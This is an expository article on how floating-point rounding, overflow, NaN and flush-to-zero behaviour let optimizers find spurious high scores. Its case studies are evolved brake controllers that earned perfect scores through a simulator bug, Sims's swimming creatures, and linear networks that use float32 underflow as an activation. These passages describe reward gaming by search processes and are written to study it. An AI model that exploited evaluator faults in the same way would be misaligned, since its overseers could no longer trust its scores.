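# Floating-point errors exploited by optimization: rounding, overflow and precision loss in simulated worlds

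## How computers store real numbers, and how the arithmetic fails

Computers usually use floating-point arithmetic to calculate with numbers that are not whole. A floating-point number consists of a sign, a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent, much like scientific notation. Only finitely many such numbers exist, so there is a largest one, a smallest positive one, and a gap between each number and the next. People who design simulators, reward functions and neural networks mostly write their equations as if the computer used real numbers and exact arithmetic.

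The real-number model is the mathematical description of a system, and the floating-point run is what a program computes on a given machine when it executes that description. People tend to speak of the two as one, and for most inputs they agree to many digits. The remaining difference matters more when an optimizer is involved, meaning any procedure that searches for high scores, such as evolution, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), a planner or a solver. The optimizer's scores come from the run, so if some inputs score well only because the arithmetic went wrong, a thorough enough search will find them and return a solution that is worthless in the model. This raises the questions of how often this happens, how to catch it, and when a proof about the model also holds for the program. The answers depend on a handful of ways the arithmetic can fail, each of which can be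 shown in a line or two of calculation.

### The formats

Nearly all processors follow IEEE 754, a standard that the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers published in 1985 and last revised in 2019 (IEEE, 2019). Before 1985, each manufacturer had its own arithmetic. *Floating-point arithmetic* (Boldo, Jeannerod and colleagues, 2023) describes machines on which a program could check that a variable was non-zero, divide by it, and still get a division-by-zero error.

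The binary formats represent each number as M × 2^(e−p+1), where M is a whole number of at most p binary digits and the exponent e lies between two fixed limits. Three formats matter most here.

| | float16 | float32 | float64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant binary digits (p) | 11 | 24 | 53 |
| The same in decimal digits, roughly | 3 | 7 | 16 |
| Largest finite value | 65,504 | 3.403 × 10³⁸ | 1.798 × 10³⁰⁸ |
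| Smallest normal value | 6.104 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.175 × 10⁻³⁸ | 2.225 × 10⁻³⁰⁸ |
| Smallest positive value | 5.960 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.401 × 10⁻⁴⁵ | 4.941 × 10⁻³²⁴ |

The last two rows differ because of subnormal numbers, which lie between zero and the smallest normal value and have fewer significant digits the closer they are to zero.

A toy format from Boldo and colleagues has three binary digits and exponents from −2 to 2. From 1 upwards, its only numbers are 1, 1.25, 1.5, 1.75, 2, 2.5, 3, 3.5, 4, 5, 6 and 7. The gap between one number and the next, called the unit in the last place or ulp, doubles at every power of two. The same happens in float32, where the ulp reaches 1 at 8,388,608 and 2 at 16,777,216, so float32 cannot represent 16,777,217. This affects coordinates in large game worlds.

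Float16 has a narrow range as well as only about three decimal digits of precision. Neural-network training turned out to be more sensitive to range than to precision, so hardware makers introduced bfloat16, a 16-bit format with nearly the range of float32 but only 8 binary digits of precision. Boldo and colleagues warn that overflow, underflow and total loss of accuracy, all fairly rare in float64, can occur very quickly in the small formats. They add that makers of machine-learning hardware often document its arithmetic so poorly that it is very hard to prove anything about an algorithm that runs on it.

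### The error of a single operation

Most real numbers fall between the numbers a computer can store. Even 0.1 does, because its binary expansion repeats forever. Goldberg (1991) points out in *What Every Computer Scientist Should Know About Floating-Point Arithmetic* that, with 24 binary digits, the nearest available number to 0.1 is 1.10011001100110011001101 × 2⁻⁴. The difference between an exact result and the number the computer stores for it is the rounding error.

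IEEE 754 keeps this error as small as it can be for one operation. Addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and square root must all return what one would get by computing the exact result and then rounding it. By default the rounding goes to the nearest floating-point number, and in a tie to the one whose last binary digit is even. The error is therefore at most half an ulp. For a result of size between 2^e and 2^(e+1), half an ulp is 2^(e−p), which is at most 2^(−p) times the result itself. This gives the standard model of floating-point arithmetic:

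fl(a op b) = (a op b)(1 + d), with |d| ≤ u = 2^(−p)

Almost all error analysis is based on this formula, in which fl(…) is the stored result and op is one of the four basic operations. The bound u, called the unit round-off, is about 4.9 × 10⁻⁴ in float16, 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ in float32 and 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ in float64.

The rounding model (a op b)(1 + d), where d is small, does not hold for every result. When a product or quotient falls below the smallest normal value, its relative error can be anything up to 100%. The model then needs an extra absolute term, h, and becomes (a op b)(1 + d) + h, where |h| is at most half the smallest positive number and at least one of d and h is zero. Sums and differences do not need the extra term, since results that small are always exact. When a result passes the largest finite value, no small d can describe the error, and no similar correction exists.

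Recent error analyses exclude some or all overflow and underflow by assumption. *Mechanizing Olver's Error Arithmetic* (2025) uses the plain model and excludes both. *Probabilistic Floating-Point Round-Off Analysis via Concentration Inequalities* (2026) includes the underflow term but assumes that nothing overflows. *Adaptive Precision Cholesky with Error Guarantees* (2026) keeps the underflow term only for rounding to the lower precision, on the grounds that underflow in the high-precision steps is tiny and unlikely. These assumptions are sensible for a matrix from an engineering problem, but they are much harder to justify when an optimizer picks the input, because the input no longer comes from the distribution under which such events are unlikely.

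### Small errors that do not stay small

The model covers one operation at a time, and familiar laws of algebra can fail when several are chained. Floating-point addition, for example, is not associative, so the result can depend on where the brackets go. In float64, the ulp near 2⁵⁵ is 8, so 1 + 2⁵⁵ rounds to 2⁵⁵. As a result, (1 + 2⁵⁵) − 2⁵⁵ gives 0, while 1 + (2⁵⁵ − 2⁵⁵) gives 1.

The same effect can stall a long sum. The series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, but if a program adds the terms from left to right in float32, the total stops changing after about two million terms. The total is then between 8 and 16, where the ulp is 2⁻²⁰, and every further term is less than half an ulp, so rounding discards it. The error in the total then grows without limit as more terms are added, even though the relative error of each addition is well within the bound u.

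Subtraction can lose more accuracy in fewer steps, through what is called catastrophic cancellation. Goldberg gives an example with three decimal digits, computing b² − 4ac for b = 3.34, a = 1.22 and c = 2.28. The exact value is 0.0292, but b² rounds to 11.2 and 4ac rounds to 11.1, so the computed difference is 0.1, more than three times the exact value. The subtraction itself is exact, as it always is when two floating-point numbers are within a factor of two of each other. The error comes from rounding the two products, because subtracting them cancels their correct leading digits and leaves mostly rounding error.

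A cleaner case, which goes back to a textbook by the numerical analyst Nicholas Higham, is the function

f(x) = (1 − cos x)/x²

The function f(x) = (1 − cos x)/x² never exceeds 0.5, because 1 − cos x equals 2 sin²(x/2) and the sine of an angle is never larger in size than the angle. For small x, f(x) is extremely close to 0.5. At x = 10⁻⁸, the exact cosine is about 1 − 5 × 10⁻¹⁷. The float64 numbers just below 1 are spaced 2⁻⁵³ (about 1.11 × 10⁻¹⁶) apart, so the exact cosine is slightly nearer to 1 than to the next number down. The program therefore stores cos x as 1, computes 1 − cos x as 0, and returns f(x) = 0.

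Slightly larger inputs fall on the other side of the halfway point:

| x | Computed 1 − cos x | Computed f(x) | True f(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 × 10⁻⁸ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1.06 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.11 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.988 | 0.5 |
| 1.10 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.11 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.918 | 0.5 |
| 1.20 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.11 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.771 | 0.5 |

The third row agrees with the output of UNSW's *double catastrophe*, a short teaching program, and the fourth with Charles University's *Demonstration of rounding error issues*. In real arithmetic f never exceeds 0.5, but in floating point it spikes close to 1 just above x = 1.054 × 10⁻⁸ and is 0 immediately to the left of the spike. An optimizer that searches for the largest value of f and samples finely enough around zero will report the spike as its best result, even though every operation in the calculation obeyed the standard model.

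Rewriting the formula as 2 sin²(x/2)/x² fixes the error in this case. The new formula gives 0.5 throughout because it contains no subtraction. This fix works when someone has noticed the problem and the formula is short.

### Overflow, infinity and NaN

Overflow occurs when a result is too large for its format. In float16, even 256 × 256 overflows, because 65,536 is past the format's limit, and the stored result is infinity. IEEE 754 has positive and negative infinity, and ordinary rounding to nearest turns every overflow into the infinity with the same sign as the result.

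Overflow is often harmless. If x⁵ overflows in the expression 3 + 1/x⁵, then 1/x⁵ becomes 0 and the answer is 3, which is almost exactly right. But an intermediate result can overflow even when the final result would not. Boldo and colleagues compute the long side of a right triangle whose short sides are 3 × 2⁵¹⁰ and 4 × 2⁵¹⁰. The answer should be 5 × 2⁵¹⁰, which is well within the range of float64. The obvious program squares the short sides first, and it returns infinity because the larger square, 2¹⁰²⁴, overflows.

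The infinity can also disappear during later arithmetic. Another of their examples is x²/√(x³ + 1), which is close to √x for large x. At x = 2⁴⁰⁰, x³ overflows to infinity but x² remains finite. A finite number divided by infinity is 0, so the program returns 0 instead of about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰. The result gives no sign that an overflow occurred. If an optimizer were minimizing this expression, 2⁴⁰⁰ would look like an excellent choice.

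Some operations on infinities have no sensible answer, so their result is stored as NaN, for "not a number". If a = 10³⁰⁸ in float64, then a + a overflows to infinity, and (a + a) − (a + a) becomes infinity minus infinity, which gives NaN, although the answer in real arithmetic is 0. The standard also prescribes NaN for 0/0, infinity divided by infinity, zero times infinity and the square root of a negative number. The function f from above also produces NaN at x = 10⁻¹⁷⁰, because the square of x is too small to store and becomes 0, and the program then divides 0 by 0.

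Nearly every operation with a NaN input returns NaN, so a NaN tends to spread through a calculation. Any greater-than comparison involving a NaN is false, so a NaN can pass checks written for ordinary numbers.

By default, none of these events stops the program. The processor returns the infinity or the NaN, raises a status flag and continues. This is reasonable, because a computation with thousands of outputs should not stop when one unimportant number goes wrong. A program can read the flags, but Boldo and colleagues call checking them on modern processors without a serious loss of speed "an almost hopeless task".

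### Underflow, with and without flush to zero

At the other end of the range, underflow occurs when a non-zero result is too small for normal storage. The standard provides subnormal numbers for this case, which let results lose digits gradually as they approach zero. For example, x = 4.0 × 10⁻³⁰⁸ and y = 2.4 × 10⁻³⁰⁸ are both normal in float64. Their difference, 1.6 × 10⁻³⁰⁸, is below the smallest normal value but can be stored as a subnormal number, so 1/(x − y) correctly comes out at about 6.25 × 10³⁰⁷.

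Many machines can run with flush to zero, a setting that replaces every result below the smallest normal number with zero. If x and y differ by less than that number, x − y is computed as 0 and 1/(x − y) as infinity, even if the program first checks that x and y are different. Pre-1985 machines had more or less the same problem.

People turn the setting on for speed, because circuits that handle subnormals need extra shifting and some processors fall back on slow internal routines to process them. Intel (2025) recommends two separate switches on its processors for making programs faster, flush-to-zero and denormals-are-zero ("denormal" is an older word for subnormal). Flush-to-zero replaces subnormal results with zero, while denormals-are-zero makes an operation treat subnormal inputs as zero, as one participant explains in *Gevent breaks floating point subnormals*, a discussion among Python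 programmers. The inputs stay unchanged in memory. For example, a test program in *-Ofast and -ffast-math non-local effects* classifies 8.487983 × 10⁻³¹⁴ as subnormal with one compiler option and as zero with another, but prints the same non-zero digits in both cases.

IEEE 754 lets a programmer request the flushing of results for a block of code, but a library can also turn it on without the programmer requesting it. *Gevent breaks floating point subnormals* describes a Python library that turns both switches on when a program imports it, and *Someone’s Been Messing With My Subnormals!* (2022) traces the same fault to a handful of packages built with a compiler option for faster mathematics. Through dependencies, more than 2,500 Python packages could bring the changed arithmetic into any program that used them. The same source code on the same machine may therefore compute x − y as zero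 in one run and nonzero in another, and the cause may be a library unrelated to the calculation.

### Integers, and the step from one kind of number to the other

Integers also have a largest value, but a result that exceeds it usually wraps around instead of becoming infinity. The largest signed 32-bit integer is 2,147,483,647, and adding 1 to it gives −2,147,483,648 on nearly all hardware. There is usually no error. Under *The Java Virtual Machine Specification*, for example, the only integer operations that can raise an exception are division and remainder by zero. The C standard leaves signed overflow undefined, so a compiler may assume that it never happens.

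A floating-point score that overflows upwards stays at the top of the scale, but an integer score that overflows jumps to the opposite end. An optimizer can therefore turn a penalty into a reward by making it large enough.

Then there is the conversion of a floating-point number to an integer, which programs perform all the time, for example to find the grid cell that contains a position. IEEE 754 classes an out-of-range conversion as an invalid operation and does not fix the result. Languages have filled the gap in their own ways. Take the number 3,000,000,000 and convert it to a signed 32-bit integer:

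- Java returns the nearest value that fits, 2,147,483,647. Rust does the same since a change recorded in GitHub's *Rollup merge of #71269*; before that the result was undefined.
- JavaScript, when it needs a 32-bit integer, wraps around and returns −1,294,967,296, according to the rules that Libre-SOC's *Floating-point to Integer Conversion Overview* tabulates.
- C leaves the result undefined. The usual instruction on Intel processors returns −2,147,483,648 for everything out of range, however large and of whichever sign.

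In C, converting the same floating-point number to an integer can even give different results within one program if the number is too large for the integer type. Cuoq (2013), in *The overflow when converting from float to integer is undefined behavior*, converted 2³¹ twice. The compiler did one conversion in advance and the processor did the other at run time, and the program printed 2147483647 and −2147483648.

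Number conversions can give surprising results even when their rules are well defined. Java converts a floating-point number to an 8-bit integer in two steps, first converting it to a 32-bit integer and then keeping the lowest 8 bits. Positive infinity becomes 2,147,483,647 in the first step. The lowest 8 bits of that number are all ones, which represent −1 as a signed 8-bit integer. Oracle's published rules for the language list this result. In OpenJDK's *wrong conversion of floating-point MAX_VALUE and Infinity to integral types* (1997), a tester reported that an early Java system for Windows returned 0 instead of −1 for the largest float64 number.

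### Calculating with bounds

Interval arithmetic stores a lower and an upper bound on the true value instead of a single approximation. At each step, it rounds the lower bound down and the upper bound up, so the exact result always stays between them. For example, the difference of two intervals [a, b] and [c, d] is [a − d, b − c] before rounding.

Interval arithmetic evaluates 1 + 2⁵⁵ − 2⁵⁵ from left to right, giving first [2⁵⁵, 2⁵⁵ + 8] and then [0, 8]. The final interval is wide, but it contains the true value 1. For f at x = 10⁻⁸, the cosine lies in [1 − 1.11 × 10⁻¹⁶, 1], and the quotient is roughly [0, 1.11]. An ordinary program returns 0 with no sign of error, whereas this interval contains 0.5 and its width shows that the formula has lost all its significant digits. According to Boldo and colleagues, interval arithmetic takes roughly twice the computing time.

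Interval arithmetic always gives valid bounds, but they may be too wide to be useful. For example, if x is any number in [0, 1], then x − x is exactly 0. Interval arithmetic does not track that the two operands are the same quantity, so it computes the lower bound as 0 − 1 and the upper bound as 1 − 0, and returns [−1, 1]. The overestimate would be the same without any rounding. Splitting [0, 1] into ten equal pieces and treating each separately narrows the result to [−0.1, 0.1], but this takes ten times the work, and the number of pieces grows quickly with the number of inputs.

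Real programs contain x − x in less obvious forms. Newton's method for solving equations improves a guess by subtracting an estimate of its error, so the same error appears twice with opposite signs. In ordinary floating-point arithmetic, the guesses usually converge on the solution, but a literal translation into interval arithmetic makes the intervals wider at every step. To get a useful enclosure of the solution, the programmer has to rearrange the method by hand, evaluating the function at the midpoint of the interval and intersecting each new interval with the old one.

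## The evolved aircraft brake that registered zero force

In the examples so far, a person chose inputs to make the arithmetic fail. In the late 1990s, an evolutionary search found such inputs without anyone looking for them. Robert Feldt, a researcher at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg, was evolving programs to brake landing aircraft. Almost immediately, the search produced programs that scored perfectly because of a fault in his simulator. A later retelling describes an overflow that turned an enormous force into zero. Feldt's earlier description attributes the fault to a NaN, which fits the arithmetic better.

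### The braking task

Feldt was interested in fault-tolerant software, not in simulators. One way to protect a critical system is to run several different programs for the same job and let them vote, which works as long as most of them do not fail on the same input. Paying a separate team to write each version is expensive, so Feldt (1998), in *Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming*, proposed evolving the versions instead. Genetic programming starts with a population of random programs, scores each one, and builds the next generation by combining parts of the better programs and changing some parts at random.

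His test case was a system that stops aircraft on a runway. The aircraft hooks a cable that pulls tape off two drums, and a computer sets the brake pressure on the drums. After every 10 metres of cable, the evolved program receives the length of cable out and the drum's rotation speed, and returns the pressure for the next 10 metres. The aircraft weigh between 4,000 and 25,000 kg and arrive at 30 to 100 metres per second, with a kinetic energy of at most 8.81 × 10⁷ joules.

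The task is hard because the program does not receive the aircraft's mass. Stopping the most energetic aircraft within the 335 metres of tape takes an average force of about 263 kilonewtons. That force slows a 25,000 kg aircraft at a tolerable 1.1 g or so, but it would slow a 4,000 kg aircraft at 6.7 g, more than twice what the rules allow for the pilot. A good program therefore has to infer the mass from how the drum responds to the brake.

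To score the programs, Feldt used an existing simulator, ported from C to Java. It calculates the aircraft's position, speed and retardation (its rate of slowing down), and the forces in the system, in time steps of 62.5 milliseconds. It is a simple mechanical model, without the inertia of the hydraulics or the bouncing of an elastic tape. Each simulated landing could fail in four ways:

| Criterion | The program fails if |
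|---|---|
| Overrun | the aircraft has not stopped within 335 m |
| Cable | the force in the cable or tape exceeds 360 kN |
| Retardation | the pilot experiences more than 2.8 g |
| Hook force | the force on the aircraft exceeds its structural limit, which depends on its mass and speed |

An overrun incurred 80% of the maximum penalty for that criterion, and the rest depended on the aircraft's speed at the end of the tape. Some runs also added a small penalty for stopping away from a target distance. A program's score was the sum of its penalties across all four criteria and 25 test aircraft, so a perfect program scored zero. Each run kept 1,000 programs for 200 generations, or as many as five million simulated landings, so even a fault that occurred in one landing in a million could have appeared several times.

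### A force that rolled over to zero

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of stories about evolutionary programs that surprised the people running them, includes the overflow version. Feldt, one of the paper's many co-authors, expected evolution to need many generations, but nearly perfect programs appeared almost at once, and they braked even heavy bombers efficiently. After finding no mistake in the evolutionary algorithm, he suspected the simulator.

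According to Lehman and colleagues, the fault was in how the simulator calculated the force when the aircraft's hook catches the cable. The evolved programs created a force too large for the computer to store, and the stored value sometimes rolled over to zero. The simulator then recorded no strain on the cable, the hook, the aircraft or the pilot, and the program received a perfect score for braking that would have destroyed a real aircraft.

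This explanation does not quite work for the floating-point numbers that Feldt's programs used. When these overflow, the result is infinity, and an infinite force exceeds every limit in the table and should have earned the maximum penalty. Only integers roll over, and even then the result is seldom exactly zero. In 32-bit arithmetic, 65,536 × 65,536 gives 0, but 65,537 × 65,537 gives 131,073. Dividing by the infinity in a later step could still have produced a zero, but Lehman and colleagues do not describe such a step.

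The physics is also incomplete, because zero force satisfies the cable, retardation and hook criteria but does not stop an aircraft. Even the slowest aircraft, at 30 metres per second, would run past the end of the tape after about 11 seconds and incur the overrun penalty. To give a perfect score, the simulator must either have used one force to move the aircraft and another to measure the strain, or have also failed to track the aircraft's motion correctly.

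### A NaN in the right place

Feldt had already described the episode in a paper included in his doctoral thesis, *Biomimetic Software Engineering Techniques for Dependability* (2002). He writes that the simulator did not correctly handle exceptional values from the controllers. By returning NaN at a particular point, a program could make the simulator reach its goal "without expending any energy". The trick was so effective that every program in the population soon used it. Feldt could not identify the cause from the scores alone, but the fault was easy to see once he traced a simulated landing by one of the programs. He fixed it, reviewed the simulator for similar faults and restarted the experiment.

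A NaN would explain both the missing penalties and the stopped aircraft. Any greater-than comparison with a NaN is false, so if the simulator checked whether the force was greater than 360 kN or the retardation greater than 2.8 g, the program would have received no penalty. A NaN pressure would also make the aircraft's speed and position NaN at the next time step. If the simulation ran while the speed was greater than zero, it would have ended there, and the scoring code would have treated the aircraft as stopped. The position would not have counted as greater than 335 metres either.

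This is a reconstruction, since Feldt's publications do not print the faulty code, and it depends on how he wrote the checks. A check written the other way, to pass a program only if the force is at most 360 kN, would have rejected the NaN. The two versions are equivalent for real numbers, so a programmer thinking of forces has no reason to prefer either.

A NaN would have been easy to evolve. Feldt's later paper on the same simulator, *Genetic Programming as an Explorative Tool in Early Software Development Phases*, lists addition, subtraction, multiplication and division as operations that every program could use. With these, a program can compute (x − x)/(x − x), a seven-element expression that is 0/0 for any finite x and so gives NaN. Some genetic programming systems use a protected division that returns an ordinary number when the divisor is zero, and the list does not specify which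 kind Feldt used. But half of his settings also allowed the exponential function. With 10 metres of cable out, exp(exp(10)) overflows to infinity, and subtracting it from itself gives NaN, also in seven elements. Programs in the 1998 experiment averaged about 100 elements, so either expression would have fit easily.

Both descriptions could be partly right. In the second expression, an overflow leads to a NaN. If the simulator then converted the force to an integer, Java's rules would have turned the NaN into 0. Neither description mentions such a conversion, so this is only a possibility.

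The thesis is probably more reliable than the collection. Feldt wrote it about five years after the event, while the collection appeared some twenty years after it and puts the system on an aircraft carrier instead of a runway. In both accounts, the programs got perfect scores by producing an exceptional value that the simulator mishandled. It is unclear whether there was ever an overflow, or whether the simulator recorded a force of exactly zero.

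### What the published experiment left out

The exploit does not appear in the 1998 article, the later paper on exploring requirements, or the abstract of a longer technical report, *An Experiment on Using Genetic Programming to Generate Multiple Software Variants* (Feldt, 1998). According to Feldt's thesis, the published numbers come from the restarted experiment. Feldt ran the system five times under each of 16 settings and tested the best program from each run on 10,000 combinations of mass and speed. The best of these 80 programs failed on 392 combinations, the average program on about 1,299 and the worst on 3,609. Many had trouble with light, fast aircraft, as one would expect if they had not learned to allow for the mass. Feldt concludes in his thesis that the braking task was too hard for the evolutionary algorithm. A perfect score after a few generations was therefore good evidence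 of a fault, though he could not have known this as clearly at the time.

In the 1998 article, Feldt warns that the evaluation environment must be free from errors, because it evaluates every program and is therefore "a single point of failure". This is a particular problem for his original purpose. Voting protects a system when different programs make different mistakes, but a fault in the simulator rewards the same mistake in all of them. If the whole population returns NaN at the same moment, a vote between its members also returns NaN. Varying the settings between runs would not have helped, because every run used the same simulator.

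Researchers normally left such exploits out of their papers. The thesis quotes Peter Bentley, also a researcher in evolutionary computation, who complained that bugs exploited by evolution "are never reported in any publication". For this reason, Lehman and colleagues asked for stories on the field's mailing lists. They received 90 submissions and published 32 anecdotes, listing the people who had submitted them as co-authors. The collection is good evidence that such exploits happen and that experienced researchers fail to foresee them. It cannot show how often they happen, since nobody counted the experiments in which nothing went wrong. The details also depend on what people remembered, and in Feldt's case the detail that matters most here is doubtful.

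### Exploits that exact arithmetic would not prevent

Many of the simulator faults in the collection have nothing to do with how computers store numbers. In the best-known example, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of jointed blocks in the early 1990s. When he selected them for swimming, some twitched small body parts very quickly, which drove them through the water at impossible speeds. Lehman and colleagues trace this to Euler's method, a simple way to calculate motion that treats speed and force as constant during each time step.

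A block on a spring shows where the free energy comes from. Let x be its displacement, v its speed, h the time step and ω a number proportional to how often it swings. Euler's method calculates the next values as

x′ = x + hv and v′ = v − hω²x

The energy is proportional to v² + ω²x². Putting in the new values gives

v′² + ω²x′² = (1 + h²ω²)(v² + ω²x²)

A real spring without friction would keep its energy, but in this simulation its energy grows at every step. With a time step of a hundredth of a second, a block that swings once a second gains about 0.4% per step, while one that swings ten times a second gains about 39%. Evolution selected for fast twitching because it produced so much energy.

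The calculation above contains no rounding, so more digits would not have stopped Sims's creatures. The simulation needed a shorter time step or a better method of integration. The same is true of the soft robots that Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved. Their simulator took longer time steps for bodies with fewer cells, and evolution reduced the number of cells until the lowest ones sank into the ground between steps. The simulator then pushed those cells out, and the energy from the push moved the robots along. Feldt's case is an arithmetic failure because a force or speed must be a real number, and a NaN is not one.

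### From a broken simulator to a testing tool

Feldt came to see the exploit as useful. Evolution had found a software fault by accident, so he tried using it to test software deliberately. For his thesis, he built WiseR, which evolves tests for Ruby code. It combines small pieces of test code and favours combinations that produce new results, such as an error that no earlier test had caused or a violation of a rule that the developer had written down. The developer then decides whether each result is correct.

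In his case study, a developer writes a function to find the largest element of a list, with a deliberate mistake that makes it skip the last element. WiseR first reports that the function crashes on an empty list, a case the developer had not considered. It then finds that the function returns the negative number for the list [−196424314, 837355386]. Later tests mix numbers and text, so the developer adds a rule that all elements must be comparable with each other.

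Feldt also used the brake programs to question the requirements. None of the programs in a larger evolved set of 400 exceeded the cable's force limit, so Feldt suggested that a weaker and perhaps cheaper cable might be enough. That suggestion is reliable only if the simulator calculates force correctly. A program that made the force NaN would have passed the same check and made the cable look stronger than necessary.

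Lehman and colleagues report that later researchers counted Feldt's papers among the important early works of search-based software engineering, which uses optimizers to solve software development problems. The idea predates his aircraft work. His thesis cites a 1996 study by Jones and colleagues that used a genetic algorithm to generate test data, and work by Nigel Tracey and colleagues that searched for inputs causing exceptions in a safety-critical system. Feldt did not compare evolution with random testing in the WiseR case study, so the study did not show that evolution was necessary. He omitted the comparison partly because it was unclear how much of WiseR's stored knowledge about useful tests a fair random search should have.

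## Linear neural networks that compute with rounding

Feldt removed the fault in his simulator and started again. In 2017 Jakob Foerster, then a researcher at OpenAI, instead built a neural network that could do well on its task only by exploiting a failure in floating-point arithmetic, and he trained it successfully with an evolutionary search. His OpenAI post, *Nonlinear computation in deep linear networks*, is short and omits several checks. Researchers have since run some of those checks, and mathematicians have proved how much a network can compute this way.

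### Why a stack of linear layers equals one layer

A neural network passes a list of numbers x through a series of layers. A linear layer multiplies the list by a matrix of weights W and adds a list of constants b, called biases. Two such layers in a row give

W₂(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ = (W₂W₁)x + (W₂b₁ + b₂)

The right-hand side is again a matrix times x plus a constant, so a single layer can replace the two, and repeating this step reduces any number of layers to one. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013) draws the standard conclusion that depth adds no expressive power to a linear network, although it does change how the network learns.

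A single linear layer cannot compute even simple functions such as "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Any function of the form f(x, y) = mx + ny + c satisfies f(0,0) + f(1,1) = f(0,1) + f(1,0), because both sides equal m + n + 2c. For exclusive or, the left side is 0 and the right side is 2. Designers therefore apply a nonlinear activation function after each layer, commonly ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

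Merging the layers relies on the distributive and associative laws, and floating-point arithmetic obeys neither. In most networks the resulting discrepancy is tiny. Foerster wanted to know whether he could make it large enough to serve as an activation function.

### A threshold at the smallest normal number

The smallest positive normal number in float32 is 2⁻¹²⁶, which Foerster calls min. The next number is only 2⁻¹⁴⁹ larger, so the gap between zero and min is 2²³ times wider than the next gap (the post gives 2²⁰). Subnormal numbers would fill the wide gap, but TensorFlow, the machine-learning library Foerster used, flushed them to zero in its own operations. Only the matrix multiplications, which a separate Nvidia library carried out, kept subnormals.

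Foerster's network takes the 784 pixels of an image, passes them through two layers of 512 units and returns ten scores, with no activation functions. The code divides the first layer's output by 2¹²⁵, keeps the numbers at that scale through the second layer, and multiplies by 2¹²⁵ at the end. In real-number arithmetic, the division and multiplication cancel.

In the floating-point run they matter a great deal. Let z be the value that a unit would have without the scaling. The program tries to store z × 2⁻¹²⁵, which is smaller than min exactly when z is between −½ and ½. Apart from ordinary rounding, each unit therefore returns

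t(z) = z if |z| ≥ ½, and t(z) = 0 otherwise

The function t is not linear, because t(0.4) + t(0.4) is 0 but t(0.8) is 0.8. The code also divides the biases of the second and third layers by 2¹²⁵, so any of those biases smaller than ½ has no effect.

If the hardware had kept subnormals throughout, the gaps between stored values near zero would have been only 2⁻²⁴ (about 6 × 10⁻⁸) on the scale of z, and the network would have been linear to roughly seven digits. The same weights would therefore give a different classifier on a machine without the flush-to-zero setting.

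OpenAI's post shows that the order of addition can change the result, using three normal numbers, a = 2.5 min, b = −1.6 min and c = min. Adding a and b first gives 0.9 min, which the machine flushes to zero, and adding c then gives min. Adding b and c first gives −0.6 min, which is also flushed to zero, and adding a then gives 2.5 min. The exact sum is 1.9 min, so both results are wrong, and they differ by a factor of 2.5.

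The post's other example, on the distributive law, is less convincing. With a = 0.4 min, b = 0.5 min and c = 1/min, (a + b) × c is 0 while a × c + b × c is 0.9. But because a and b are themselves below the normal range, the example works only on a machine that reads subnormal inputs correctly and flushes subnormal results to zero. If the machine also treats subnormal inputs as zero, both sides are 0 and the law holds. Normal inputs avoid this problem. With a = 1.5 min and b = −min, the sum a + b is 0.5 min, which the machine flushes to zero, so (a + b) × c is 0 while a × c + b × c is 1.5 − 1 = 0.5.

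### Why backpropagation misses the threshold

Programmers usually train networks by backpropagation, which calculates how the score would change with each weight by multiplying together the derivatives of all the operations between them. The library takes these derivatives from the real-number formulas, so the derivative of z + b with respect to z is 1. Flushing comes from a hardware setting and is not an operation in the program, so backpropagation leaves it out of the product. For a unit with z = 0.3, the output is 0 and stays 0 when z changes slightly, so the correct derivative is 0, but backpropagation uses 1. It therefore calculates improvements for a linear network without flushing, which differs from the network that actually runs.

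Evolution strategies need only the scores. The method adds random noise to the weights many times, runs the network each time, and moves the weights towards the versions that scored well. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, give the estimate that it uses for the direction of improvement:

(1/Nσ) × the sum of vᵢF(μ + σvᵢ) over N trials

Here μ is the current list of weights, vᵢ is a list of normally distributed random numbers, σ sets the amount of noise and F is the score of an actual run. The formula contains no derivative of F, so any rounding or flushing in the run affects the estimate.

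It also works with sudden jumps, because averaging over the noise smooths them. Suppose a score is 1 when z is at least ½ and 0 otherwise. At z = 0.4 the derivative is zero, so it doesn't show which way to move z. With noise of σ = 0.1, about 16% of trials land above the threshold at z = 0.4, and about 31% at z = 0.45. The average score rises as z approaches ½, so the estimate points toward higher z.

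### The results on handwritten digits

Foerster tested the network on MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. Trained by backpropagation, the linear network classified 94% of the training images and 92% of the test images correctly. Trained by evolution strategies with activations near min, it classified over 99% of the training images and 96.7% of the test images correctly.

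In OpenAI's post, Foerster credits the improvement to the nonlinearity of float32, but he also changed the training method and reports no control experiments. The obvious control would be to train the same network with evolution strategies at an ordinary scale, where flushing never happens. He could also have run the trained weights with subnormals enabled, or multiplied the three weight matrices together and tested the resulting single layer. If the explanation is right, accuracy should fall in both cases. Training by backpropagation with t(z) written into the program would have separated the effect of the threshold from that of the search. The post also omits how many runs he made, how much noise he used and how long training took.

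The explanation is still probably correct. No training method can make a truly linear network better than the best linear classifier, so better training could account for the result only if some linear classifier gets more than 99% of the training images right. That is unlikely, because linear methods usually score close to the backpropagation figures.

Foerster, now at Oxford, is a senior author on the 2025 paper by Sarkar and colleagues, which applies evolution strategies on a much larger scale. They trained a small language model that uses only integer arithmetic, with up to 1,048,576 noisy versions of the model per update. Its test error was 3.40 bits per byte, against 3.58 for a float32 model trained by backpropagation. The two models have different designs, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the arithmetic.

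### Murphy's half-precision networks

The programmer Tom Murphy VII, who publishes as Tom 7, ran the missing kind of control in *GradIEEEnt half decent* (2023). The paper is humorous and appeared in the Association for Computational Heresy's *A Record of the Proceedings of SIGBOVIK 2023*, the proceedings of a joke conference at Carnegie Mellon University, but its experiments are real.

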